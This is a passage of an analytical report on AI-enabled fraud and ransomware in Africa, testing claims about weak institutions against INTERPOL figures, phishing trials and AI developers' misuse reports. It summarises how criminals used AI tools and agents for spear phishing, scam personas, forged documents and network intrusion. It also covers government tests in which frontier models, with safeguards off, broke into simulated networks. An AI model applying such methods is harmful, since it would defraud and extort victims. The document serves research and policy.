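# AI-enabled fraud and ransomware in countries with weak institutions

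## What is claimed about weak institutions and AI-enabled harm?

AI-enabled fraud and ransomware are crimes in which offenders use artificial intelligence for at least one step, such as writing a deceptive message, imitating a voice or producing malicious code. The term describes the method and does not imply that AI caused the crime. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and some African researchers argue that such crimes do the most damage where police, regulators and technical response teams are weakest. These institutions are easiest to see in a small theft in which nobody has reported any use of AI.

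### Who could have stopped the theft

Diana makes shea butter products in Bolgatanga, in northern Ghana. One day she closed her shop and left GH¢2,000 in takings, enough to buy the week's raw materials, in her mobile money wallet. Mobile money is a payment account tied to a phone number and usually run by a telecom company. Customers need no bank account because local agents take in and pay out cash. Thirty-seven minutes later, three withdrawals of GH¢22, GH¢1,950 and GH¢35 had emptied Diana's wallet. She told Smith and Aidoo (2025), reporting for the Ghanaian outlet The Fourth Estate, that the money went to an unregistered line on the Telecel network. She still did not know how the thief got in.

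Seven kinds of institution can prevent a theft like this one or repair some of the damage.

| Institution | Before or during the theft | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom company | Checks who is registering a line or asking for a replacement SIM card | Restores a stolen number and gives investigators its records |
| Bank or wallet provider | Spots unusual transfers and holds them | Freezes the receiving account and returns what is left |
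| Regulator | Sets rules on identity checks, security and customer protection | Penalises firms that broke the rules |
| CERT | Warns companies and the public about current threats | Takes reports, works out how far an incident reaches and coordinates the response |
| Police cybercrime unit | Disrupts groups it already knows | Traces the money and secures evidence |
| Prosecutor | Deters offenders, if convictions are likely | Brings the case to court and seeks confiscation |
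| Foreign police | Pass on warnings about groups that work across borders | Secure evidence, accounts and suspects abroad |

The unregistered line suggests a failure of KYC ("know your customer"), the identity check a company makes when someone opens an account or registers a SIM card. Officers at Ghana's Economic and Organised Crime Office, which investigates financial crime, told Smith and Aidoo that fraudsters also forge national identity cards to carry out SIM swaps. In a SIM swap, the offender gets the telecom company to transfer a victim's number to a SIM card the offender controls, and then receives the victim's codes and alerts. The officers said that recovering the money depends largely on how soon the victim reports the theft. Thieves can disperse mobile money within an hour, while money in a bank may take days to move, which gives investigators a chance to stop it.

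A CERT (computer emergency response team) receives reports of cyber incidents and coordinates the response. Ghana's national team, CERT-GH, takes reports from the public by text message to the short code 292. The Cyber Security Authority's *CERT-GH RFC 2350 Profile* (2021) lists its tasks as checking that an incident happened, determining its extent, contacting the organisations involved and bringing in the police if needed. Its authority covers oversight and recommendations, so a victim who wants an account frozen needs the provider or the police to do it.

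Regulation is also split among several agencies. The Bank of Ghana oversees payment providers, and the Cyber Security Authority regulates cybersecurity under a 2020 law. The National Communications Authority oversees telecom companies and runs its own response team, NCA CERT. Anthony, Sambuli and Sharma (2024), in *Security and Trust in Africa's Digital Financial Inclusion Landscape*, describe similar divisions in Kenya and Nigeria and argue that they can leave no regulator clearly accountable.

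A Kenyan case shows two of the seven institutions failing one after the other. On 6 February 2022 fraudsters swapped the SIM card of Mercy Wairimu Kariuki. She reported the swap the same day to Safaricom, the telecom company behind the mobile money service M-PESA, but Safaricom did not stop it. A Safaricom shop restored her line on the 7th. By the next morning the thieves had taken KES 4.4 million ($34,000) from her account at Diamond Trust Bank, timing the transfers around the reset of the bank's KES 2 million daily limit. According to TechCabal's *Kenyan court holds banks, telcos liable over $34,000 SIM swap fraud*, the bank argued that every payment had carried her correct PIN. The High Court found that a rapid series of transfers to unrelated accounts should have prompted questions. In June 2026 it upheld a split of liability, 60% to Safaricom and 40% to the bank.

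The court found that each company had its own duty to prevent the loss. Telecom companies now offer banks a cheap automated check on whether a number has recently moved to a new SIM card. Such checks already reduce mobile money fraud, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), though GSMA is the operators' trade body and has an interest in the product. Redress was slow even though the country has working courts and the victim could afford to use them. Kariuki's ruling came more than four years after the theft.

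If the money or the offender has crossed a border, investigators may need mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence or other help in a criminal case. Four international organisations try to make this and other cooperation easier:

- INTERPOL connects the police of 196 member countries, keeps shared databases and coordinates joint operations, including a programme against cybercrime in Africa.
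- AFRIPOL is the African Union's mechanism for police cooperation; INTERPOL's *Support for AFRIPOL* describes it as a framework for strategic, tactical and operational work in all African states.
- The African Union, the continent's organisation of states, adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, and coordinates African positions on AI policy.
- The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, ranks countries' cybersecurity efforts and runs exercises for CERTs, including one with INTERPOL in Brazzaville in July 2025.

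None of them can order a bank in Accra to freeze an account. National authorities hold that power, so the argument about weak institutions is mostly about states.

### Four versions of the claim

Institutional capacity means the staff, skills, tools, legal powers and money that let public bodies prevent, investigate and repair harm. Neal Jetton, INTERPOL's cybercrime director, writes in the foreword to its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) that cybercrime "flourishes where digital adoption outpaces legislation", technical capacity and the ability of police to act on digital evidence. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) accept that Africans may use AI less than people elsewhere, but consider the risks of AI "potentially more severe given existing vulnerabilities and resource constraints".

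Both statements are plausible, and both are too loose to test. "Flourishes" could refer to the number of attacks, the money taken, the chance of getting away with it or the number of people who take up fraud for a living. These come apart in practice, so it is worth separating four versions of the claim. Compared with other countries, in countries with weak institutional capacity:

1. offenders attack people and organisations more often;
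2. victims lose more relative to their income;
3. victims recover less of what they lost, and recover it more slowly;
4. more offenders have their base, and they also harm people abroad.

The first three all bear on exposure, the harm a population can expect from a threat, given how often attacks come, how often they succeed and how much victims recover. In simplified form:

exposure = attacks × share that succeed × average loss × (1 − share recovered)

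The versions need separate evidence because one can be true while another is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country with strong institutions sees 100 attempted frauds a year per 1,000 people. Two per cent succeed, the average theft is $200, and victims get 40% back. Thieves take $400 and victims end up $240 poorer. A country with weak institutions sees only 60 attempts per 1,000 people, of which 3% succeed. The average theft is the same, but victims get only 5% back. Thieves take $360, less than in the first country, but victims end up $342 poorer. Version 1 is false here and version 3 is true, and the second country has the higher exposure. If incomes there are a quarter of those in the first country, version 2 is true as well.

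Evidence for version 1 would be a count of attempts per person or account, made the same way in every country. Security companies mostly publish counts of detections, which are events flagged by their products, not victims or successful attacks. A country where many computers run a company's product will have many detections even if offenders don't target that country more than others.

Assessing version 2 requires comparing losses with incomes, but the loss figures in circulation are doubtful. Anthony and colleagues repeat an estimate that cybercrime costs Africa about $4 billion a year and cuts the continent's gross domestic product (GDP) by 10%. These figures are inconsistent. GSMA puts the mobile industry's contribution in 2025 at $240 billion, or 7.8% of African GDP, which implies an economy of roughly $3.1 trillion. Four billion dollars is about 0.13% of that. Indirect damage could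 add to the loss, but hardly enough to multiply it by 75. Continental totals also hide the losses version 2 is about, because a theft too small to make headlines can cost a trader like Diana a week's stock.

For version 3, there is at least a figure from Ghana. MyJoyOnline reports that in 2024 the financial sector recovered GH¢3 million of an estimated GH¢83 million at risk from fraud, or just under 4%. That looks very poor, but recovery after fraud may be low nearly everywhere, so supporting the claim requires a comparable figure from a country with stronger institutions.

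Version 4 differs from the other claims because many of the victims live elsewhere. The standard example is business email compromise (BEC), in which someone poses as a manager or supplier by email to divert a payment. INTERPOL, drawing on Microsoft's research, describes BEC groups based in South Africa, active since 2017, that mainly target companies in the United States. South Africa also has one of the continent's most advanced financial markets, so offenders may operate there because of good connections and banks rather than a lack of policing. Arrest figures cannot settle this, because a better police force will normally arrest more people.

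Even if all four versions held for cybercrime in general, they would not show that AI adds more harm in weak-capacity countries than elsewhere. It might, if AI mainly raises the number of attacks and the share that succeed, and strong institutions can absorb the increase while weak ones cannot. Albert Naa, a cybersecurity expert whom Smith and Aidoo interviewed in Ghana, says AI has made cybercrime more accessible and its deceptions harder to detect, but this could be just as true in countries with strong institutions, such as Denmark.

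The AI step also brings AI companies into the argument. Much of the policy debate concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Several of the companies that build them have published safety commitments, in which they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to act when a model reaches set thresholds. African governments have had little means of checking these commitments themselves. Segun and colleagues found no AI safety institute in Africa in 2025, and found concrete work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states measured.

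### Why Africa, and why not as one case

Africa is the obvious place to test the claim because digital payment has spread so far there, often ahead of the institutions meant to protect it. INTERPOL counts more than 1.1 billion mobile subscriptions, but many people hold several. Telco Magazine's *GSMA Forecasts Africa's Mobile Growth Surge* reports 710 million individual subscribers in 2024, or 47% of the population. Only 416 million used mobile internet, so fraudsters could reach nearly 300 million subscribers by call or text message but not with, say, a fake video on social media.

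Mobile money is more concentrated in Africa than phones are. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) lists 1.2 billion registered African accounts for 2025, of which 347 million were active in a given month. These accounts carried $1.4 trillion in transactions, about two thirds of the world total. If weak institutions make fraud against such accounts worse, the effect should be visible in Africa.

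But it would be a mistake to read a result for "Africa" off these totals. The continent has 54 or 55 states, depending on whether one counts Western Sahara as the African Union does, and the regions barely resemble one another:

| Region | Active monthly accounts, 2025 | Value of transactions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 193 million | $806 billion |
| West Africa | 104 million | $498 billion |
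| Central Africa | 39 million | $105 billion |
| North Africa | 6 million | $15 billion |
| Southern Africa | 5 million | $8 billion |

These are Storchi's figures. A mobile money fraud that is routine in Kenya has few possible targets in much of Southern Africa. INTERPOL describes high connectivity and high-impact incidents there. It associates West Africa with frequent reports of fraud and scams, and Central Africa with botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and deception that victims seldom report.

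Institutions are also weak in different ways in different countries, so a single ranking by "capacity" would hide most of what matters to a fraudster. Anthony and colleagues judge that Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria arguably have adequate cybersecurity policies but enforce or coordinate them poorly. In 2024 they found that South Africa had no national cyber strategy and had much stronger rules for banks than for telecom companies. Cameroon was relying on a cybersecurity law from 2010, and only 16% of the financial technology firms surveyed there reported safeguarding their apps. The Central African Republic, after years of conflict, had very limited financial and digital systems and was trying to launch a national cryptocurrency.

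Capacity can also change quickly. Ghana's national cybersecurity agency grew from three staff in 2017 to more than 100 in 2023, according to the World Bank. Reported fraud cases rose from 16,733 in 2024 to 24,778 in 2025, according to Bank of Ghana figures in Graphic Online's *75 Bank staff dismissed as fraud cases surge 48%*. The total value at risk rose only from GH¢99 million to GH¢101 million, so the average case shrank by almost a third. Offenders may have turned to smaller victims, or payment companies may have begun to report small thefts that they used to ignore. The case count alone therefore cannot show whether a country is losing control of fraud or has started to keep better records.

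## What does AI change in fraud and ransomware?

Much of the work in fraud is ordinary office work, such as finding people, writing to them, keeping conversations going and producing convincing documents. AI does this very cheaply, and offenders now also use it to break into networks. It helps them much less with getting the money out. AI should mainly increase the number of attacks. Its effect on the share that succeed is less certain, and recovery still depends on banks, telecom companies and police.

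### A fraud, stage by stage

An offender needs information about a recipient to tailor a message. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read web search results about a person and condense them into a profile. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested a tool that does this and found its profiles accurate in 88% of cases. People who leave few traces online are harder to profile, which gives some protection to the many African mobile subscribers who don't use mobile internet. However, stolen data can provide the missing information. INTERPOL, using data from the security company S2W, reports that African material on dark-web forums rose 62% in one year. Most of it is identity documents, SIM card PINs, banking credentials and mobile money details.

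The next stage is first contact with the target. In *Scam operations* (2025), ChatGPT's developer OpenAI describes fraud networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They added AI to their existing methods, mostly to translate, write messages and produce posts for social media accounts. One group, very likely in Nigeria, asked the AI how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with advertisements and how to hide its own location. A Cambodian group invited targets to a WhatsApp chat in which half a dozen "investors" discussed their trades. The scammers had written all the parts and translated the whole conversation from Chinese at once.

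Potential victims use the same AI tools as scammers. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. However, OpenAI has an interest in reporting a high figure. Also, only people with internet access can use ChatGPT this way.

AI increases the scale of fraud most after a target replies, because romance and investment frauds need weeks of attentive conversation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, about 94 per person. But the studio still had to pay real people, one for every three AI personas, to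 appear on live video calls and follow users back on social media.

With AI, fraudsters no longer need a good mimic or a forger to impersonate someone. According to INTERPOL, a deepfake (AI-generated video or audio of a real person) of a prominent Ugandan promoted a fraudulent investment scheme that took more than $2 million before the authorities intervened. Nobody knows how much the scheme would have taken with a fake written endorsement instead. AI also makes documents easier to forge. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network that generated images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. Some of its members posed as police officers and demanded payment of fake fines. By the scammers' own accounts, the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, a small number for an organised group with such tools.

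Offenders also need accounts and SIM cards in names other than their own. INTERPOL reports that they use AI to create synthetic identities, which combine real personal data with invented details. It says this kind of fraud shifted in 2025 towards Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where there were gaps in the enforcement of KYC rules. AI forgery probably helps most where a company accepts a document or a face without checking it against a reliable register. Offenders can also get past identity checks without forgery. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking offender who lured people to an imitation verification site, let them complete a genuine identity check and took over the verified session. A SIM swap may require only a persuasive call to a telecom company's customer service.

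### Do AI-written messages work better?

Researchers have run controlled trials on one of these stages, the deceptive email, in which they count how often recipients click. Phishing means tricking people into clicking a link, giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by GPT-4 did better than ordinary scam emails but much worse than those written with an expert method based on psychological manipulation. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported another small trial, in which that gap had closed. The trial, which Heiding and colleagues have since published in a journal, compared existing scam emails with tailored emails written by human experts, by AI alone and by AI with human corrections. *Lateral Phishing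 With Large Language Models* (2024) tested a handful of templates on roughly 9,000 employees of an educational organisation, and AI-written emails again worked at least as well as human-written ones.

The most informative later study is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a trial on 7,741 staff of a German university. The system searched the web for each email address, used freely downloadable models to write a profile from the first five results, and then composed an invitation or request to fit the profile. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one. The university had told staff about the training and asked them to delete suspicious messages. It also let the test emails through its spam filter.

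| Trial | Participants | Ordinary scam email | AI-written email | Expert's tailored email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-4 | 112 | 19–28% clicked | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| 2024, published in a journal in 2026 | 101 | 12% | 54% (56% with human help) | 54% |
| 2026, German university | 7,741 | 4.1% | 3.7% generic, 10.0% tailored | 24.2% |

The rates in different rows are not comparable, because the recipients and the warnings they had received differed. In the German trial, AI-written emails without personal details got no more clicks than an old password-reset template. Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of personalisation when they conclude that it "almost triples the click rate", because the tailored emails went only to staff with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff with none. Small control groups of about 100 people each allow a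 fairer comparison. Among staff with public information, 5.6% to 7.6% clicked on the generic AI email, so personalisation raised clicks by roughly half.

The human expert did better than the AI, but at a far higher cost. The expert took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which produced 24 clicks, or one for every 29 minutes of work. The automated system cost about $0.03 per email, or 30 cents per click. Dividing the researchers' whole $150 budget by the 330 clicks gives 45 cents. To compete, a human writer as good as the expert would have to work for less than a dollar an hour. On this evidence, AI's advantage in phishing is its price more than its persuasiveness. Models newer than those in the trial may well write better emails, as Czybik and colleagues expect.

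More personal detail can also backfire. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers who knew the messages were simulated. With each added layer of detail about their job and colleagues, the odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. In the German trial, the staff with the most information online clicked least on tailored emails, at 6.3%.

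None of this evidence measures financial losses. A click on a university email is also very different from a trader approving a mobile money transfer after a phone call, which is closer to the fraud that many Africans face.

### Does fluency remove a language barrier?

Clumsy grammar used to give many foreign scammers away, and speakers of less-used languages were also protected because few foreigners could write in their languages. Language models could remove both obstacles, though how far they have done so depends on the language.

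Language was little barrier to fraud in French even before AI. INTERPOL finds French-language scams common in West Africa and French-language phishing messages common in Central Africa. Models can now help outsiders sound local. Anthropic removed an account that a Russian-speaking propagandist in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used to produce material for a local radio station. On the surface, most of it looked like the work of a Central African journalist. The aim was political, but a fraudster posing as a local official or supplier needs much the same skill.

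There is much less evidence for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. Models have had far less text to learn from in these languages than in English or French, so their writing has tended to be weaker. None of the trials above tested messages in any of the four, so it is hard to say whether the strongest models of late 2026 still make mistakes that would make a native speaker suspicious. But the language barrier is probably already low for short messages. A text about a transfer sent by mistake needs only two or three plausible sentences, and people often leave out Yoruba's tone marks when they text anyway. The barrier may be higher in a long phone call, where the offender must also follow what the victim says and answer in the right accent.

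The language barrier was also limited protection, because it kept out only foreigners. A Ghanaian or Kenyan fraudster who poses as a mobile money agent already speaks the victim's language. A foreign group that learns to write passable Hausa would be competing with local offenders who also know how the local payment services work.

Translation may do more for offenders who target people abroad. The Nigerian group looking for wealthy Latin Americans is one example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another, a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia using both typed prompts and an automated chatbot. If this is the main effect of fluency, it supports the claim that countries with weak institutions become bases for fraud against foreigners more than it supports the claim that their own residents suffer more attacks.

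### Ransomware and data extortion

Ransomware attacks follow a different sequence, in which the offenders look for a vulnerable organisation, get into its network, gain control of more of it, copy or lock data and then demand payment. Many now skip the locking and threaten to publish what they have copied, which is called data extortion. AI companies have documented this kind of attack best.

In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described an extortion campaign in which criminals used Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. The criminals targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Anthropic's report also covers the sale of AI-generated ransomware, under the heading "No-code malware".

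By 2026 offenders were handing more of their work to AI. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. In one intrusion, the offenders went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, did almost all the work in one part of that affiliate's operations.

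AI changes some stages of a ransomware attack more than others. Searching for a way in takes much less effort, since software can inspect millions of apps or devices. Inside a network, an offender no longer has to understand every unfamiliar system, because the AI can examine it and write the necessary programs. Less skilled people gain most at this stage. Extortion changes less because, although AI can sort stolen files and draft a demand, the victim still has to decide that paying is worth it.

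The techniques are mostly old. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and found no operation that relied on an entirely new method. This puts organisations that are slow to fix known weaknesses at risk. INTERPOL says the flaws that offenders exploit in African systems are well documented and easy to use, and traces the 2024 breach at Namibia's national telecom company to an administrative portal left open to the internet.

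Anthropic picked the most notable cases, and it sees only what people do with its own models. The cases establish that criminals use AI in these ways, but they can't be used to estimate how often, especially in Africa.

The evidence for AI-driven ransomware is weaker. INTERPOL's 2026 assessment presents PromptLock as an "emerging strain" that uses AI to write, adapt and run its own malicious code, but later calls it "a concept created in academia" and predicts that criminals will eventually use something similar. PromptLock therefore shows that such software can be built, but it should not count as a criminal attack. INTERPOL also describes ransomware associated with the Qilin and Akira groups as AI-driven, yet its account of the attack on Namibia's Paratus Telecom, which it links to Akira, mentions no use of AI. Its survey estimate that AI played some part in 55% of African cybercrime cases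 could be correct even if none of those cases involved ransomware written by AI.

### What the strongest models can do in tests

Demonstrations still matter because they suggest what criminals may soon be able to do. The most relevant come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models on simulated computer networks (cyber ranges). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

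Eight months later, models could defeat much stronger defences. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not planted a route in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

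The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal using the public versions should have a harder time. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The lack of defenders makes the test unrealistic for a large bank, but that condition may be fairly realistic for a district hospital or a small lender with no security staff.

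Safeguards offer less protection on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, these models trailed the best closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If that gap had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview's April result by about November 2026. But the institute cautions that the earlier gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

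Criminals' documented use of AI has so far been more modest than the tests might suggest. Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to find a flaw in its software, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). But the cyber operations that Anthropic documented up to August 2026 all used its less capable models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, to which it restricts access, or on Fable, its strongest generally available model. Offenders may have used other companies' models, or Anthropic may have missed some activity. Still, the best-documented attacks show what somewhat older AI can do with familiar techniques. The December tests suggest a further increase in capability, which criminals have not yet exploited on any visible scale.

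### What still takes people and bank accounts

In Anthropic's cases, people mostly kept control of choosing targets, reviewing the results and turning them into money. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible payoff much the same, so victims who were once not worth the effort become worth attacking. This may be the most important effect for poorer countries. At three cents a message, an offender can contact 1,000 people for $30, and one theft the size of Diana's in Bolgatanga would cover that several times over. So far this is an inference from costs, and nobody has shown that AI has drawn offenders towards small African victims.

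After deceiving a victim, the offender also has to get a payment and keep it. The Cambodian network that OpenAI banned in 2026 still had to get its victims to make a deposit or pay an "activation fee" or invented fine, and then send a screenshot as proof. The money often goes to the account of a money mule, a person who receives and passes on stolen funds, sometimes without knowing where they came from. INTERPOL reports that offenders recruit many mules through fake job advertisements. AI can write the advertisements, but a mule still needs an account that a bank or mobile money company will keep open.

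An institution can still undo a successful deception at this stage. In Senegal, fraudsters tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company through business email compromise, and the authorities froze the destination account.

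## What do the African cybercrime figures show?

INTERPOL's yearly assessment supplies many of the statistics that journalists and companies quote about cybercrime in Africa. Two figures from the 2026 edition led the news coverage. The 55% figure for AI involvement is almost certainly a share of countries, though news reports gave it as a share of cybercrime. The $484 million in losses, reported as more than double the previous year's, is the tally of one police operation.

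### How INTERPOL made its assessment

In 2025 INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries, and 36 replied through their police, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities. The response rate was 94% in West Africa, 85% in Southern Africa, 63% in Central Africa and 56% in East Africa. These rates fit a total of 36 replies if the regions sent 15, 11, 5 and 5 respectively. West Africa therefore probably supplied more than 40% of the replies, and East Africa, which handles over half of the continent's mobile money by value, about 14%. INTERPOL's report has no regional chapter on North Africa.

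The survey counts each country once, so Cabo Verde, with about half a million people, has the same weight as Nigeria, with more than 200 million. Each country accounts for 2.8 percentage points, so 97% means 35 countries and 89% means 32.

INTERPOL compared the answers with data from five organisations. TrendAI and Fortinet sell security products, S2W monitors criminal forums, and Mastercard sees attacks on payments. The Shadowserver Foundation is a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems. INTERPOL writes that the comparison served to "validate trends and eliminate reporting bias", but it can't eliminate that bias. Richer countries probably record more of their cybercrime, and organisations there probably buy more security products. Police records and company data would then both exaggerate those countries' share of cybercrime, so agreement between the two is little evidence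 that the share is accurate.

### Is AI involved in 55% of cybercrime?

INTERPOL writes that 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI in some capacity, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". The natural reading is that officials in 20 of 36 countries saw AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally. A single case cannot involve AI occasionally, and the accompanying chart lists "occasionally" and "frequently" as answer options, together with "rarely", "never" and "not sure". The percentages also match whole numbers of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47.2% and 3 of 36 is 8.3%. The combined share is 55.6%, which should round to 56%, so INTERPOL seems to have added the two rounded figures.

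That result is weak evidence of the share of crimes that involve AI. If "frequently" meant 30% of cases, "occasionally" meant 5%, and the other 16 countries had no cases involving AI, then AI would feature in about 5% of cases in the average country. These numbers are invented, and the true share could be far higher than 55%. A fluent scam message carries no sign of whether a person or an AI wrote it, and few African investigators are trained to recognise AI-generated material. INTERPOL calls the result a dramatic increase on previous years but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

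The claim grew stronger with repetition. In an August press release, INTERPOL (2026) wrote that AI "is enabling" 55% of reported cybercrimes. JURIST's *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026) says AI drives more than 55% of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* says "AI-driven cybercrime" makes up 55% of all reported digital crime. An official who ticked "occasionally" because of a few deepfake advertisements had not made any of these claims.

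INTERPOL also reports in the assessment that deepfake incidents rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, citing Smile ID, a company that sells identity checks. The assessment gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 10 to 70 or from 10,000 to 70,000.

### Did losses double?

INTERPOL puts Africa's reported losses at $192 million for 2024 and $484 million for 2025, and says victims increased from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the increase in victims mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen credentials and automated deception. The footnote for the losses cites Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* (2025). That report reviews threats worldwide and mostly covers the year to June 2025, so it could not contain a loss total for the whole of 2025.

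Microsoft did publish the figures elsewhere. They appear in a press release for African readers, Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), as the "total value of cybercrime". The release credits the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025), a report on a project in which companies and researchers map criminal networks. The Forum, in turn, took the numbers from INTERPOL. They are the results of two police operations that INTERPOL coordinated and that the project supported with research:

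| | Operation Serengeti | Operation Serengeti 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 September to 31 October 2024 | June to August 2025 |
| Participants | 19 African countries | 18 African countries and the United Kingdom |
| Arrests | 1,006 | 1,209 |
| Victims | 35,224 | 87,858 |
| Losses | $192,976,558 | $484,965,199 |
| Value recovered | $43,964,537 | $97,418,228 |
| Malicious networks taken down | 134,089 | 11,432 |

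All four headline numbers match. Apparently, the Forum and Microsoft had repeated the results of INTERPOL's own operations, and INTERPOL then reported them as totals for the continent. Newspapers made the same mistake. The Guardian Nigeria's *Microsoft alerts Africa to AI-facilitated attacks, $484m losses to cybercriminals* presents the losses as a finding of Microsoft's report.

The tallies are a poor substitute for yearly totals. They cover cases that police worked on during two or three months, and the losses in those cases may have built up over a longer period. Algeria, Mozambique and Tunisia took part only in 2024, and Chad and Seychelles only in 2025. The tallies also exclude INTERPOL's other operations, including Operation Sentinel, which INTERPOL links to $21 million of losses in late 2025. Takedowns fell from 134,089 to 11,432 while losses grew, so the growth in losses doesn't show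 that cybercrime doubled.

Some of the victims lived outside Africa. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) gives the 2024 losses as a worldwide figure. One of the groups arrested that year ran an online casino from Luanda, the capital of Angola, mainly for Brazilian and Nigerian gamblers. Such cases are evidence of where offenders are based, but they don't help estimate how much Angolans themselves can expect to lose.

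A single case in Zambia accounts for the whole increase. Investigators there identified 65,000 victims of an online investment scheme, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). The scammers advertised high returns on cryptocurrency and told people to download several apps to take part. The victims lost an estimated $300 million. Without this scheme, the 2025 tally falls to $185 million and about 23,000 victims, both below the 2024 figures.

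A fair comparison leaves out the largest case from both years. The largest one that INTERPOL described in 2024, a Kenyan card fraud, cost $8.6 million, and removing it brings that year's total down to $184 million. The two years' totals are then almost equal. Fraud in Africa may still have grown a great deal between them, but we can't tell from a trend that depends on one investigation.

The Zambian case also weakens the claim about AI. INTERPOL describes the advertising, the apps and the 15 arrests, but does not mention any use of AI. If AI-facilitated scams drove the increase, the Zambian case would probably involve AI, because it accounts for the entire increase.

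Some figures in the 2026 assessment are wrong or inconsistent. INTERPOL gives 60,000 victims for the Zambian scheme instead of 65,000, and 120 arrests for Serengeti 2.0 instead of 1,209. It seems to have used the lower arrest figure in its total of "more than 1,500" arrests in four operations. With the 1,209 it published at the time, the total would be nearly 2,700.

According to the tallies, police recovered 23% of the losses in 2024 and 20% in 2025, compared with just under 4% for Ghana's financial sector in 2024. However, such operations concentrate on cases in which police have already identified suspects and assets, and what they seize does not necessarily go back to victims. In Angola the authorities confiscated cryptocurrency-mining and computer equipment worth more than $37 million, which the government set aside to support electricity supply. If the $97 million recovered in 2025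 includes that equipment, more than a third of the total would not go to fraud victims.

### Estimates in the billions

INTERPOL also gives a much larger estimate of at least $5 billion in direct economic damage across Africa in 2025, which it attributes to a report on Kenya by the security company Serianu. An estimate of damage can reasonably exceed reported losses, because many victims never report and organisations must pay to repair their systems. But this estimate is ten times the $484 million, and INTERPOL does not explain how it was calculated.

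The often-repeated figure of $4 billion a year is of the same order of magnitude and no easier to check, though either estimate could be right. The accompanying claim that these losses cut Africa's GDP by 10% cannot be right, because that would be about $310 billion a year, more than a fifth of the value of all African mobile money transactions.

Adding indirect costs does not bring the total to 10% of GDP. The largest indirect cost that anyone has estimated is probably spending on cybersecurity, which INTERPOL puts at $15.3 billion for the whole continent. Adding all of that to the $5 billion of damage gives about 0.65% of GDP. The total could reach 10% only if fear of cybercrime prevented an enormous amount of business. It surely prevents some, but nobody has shown an effect on that scale, so the 10% claim should be dropped.

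### What security companies count

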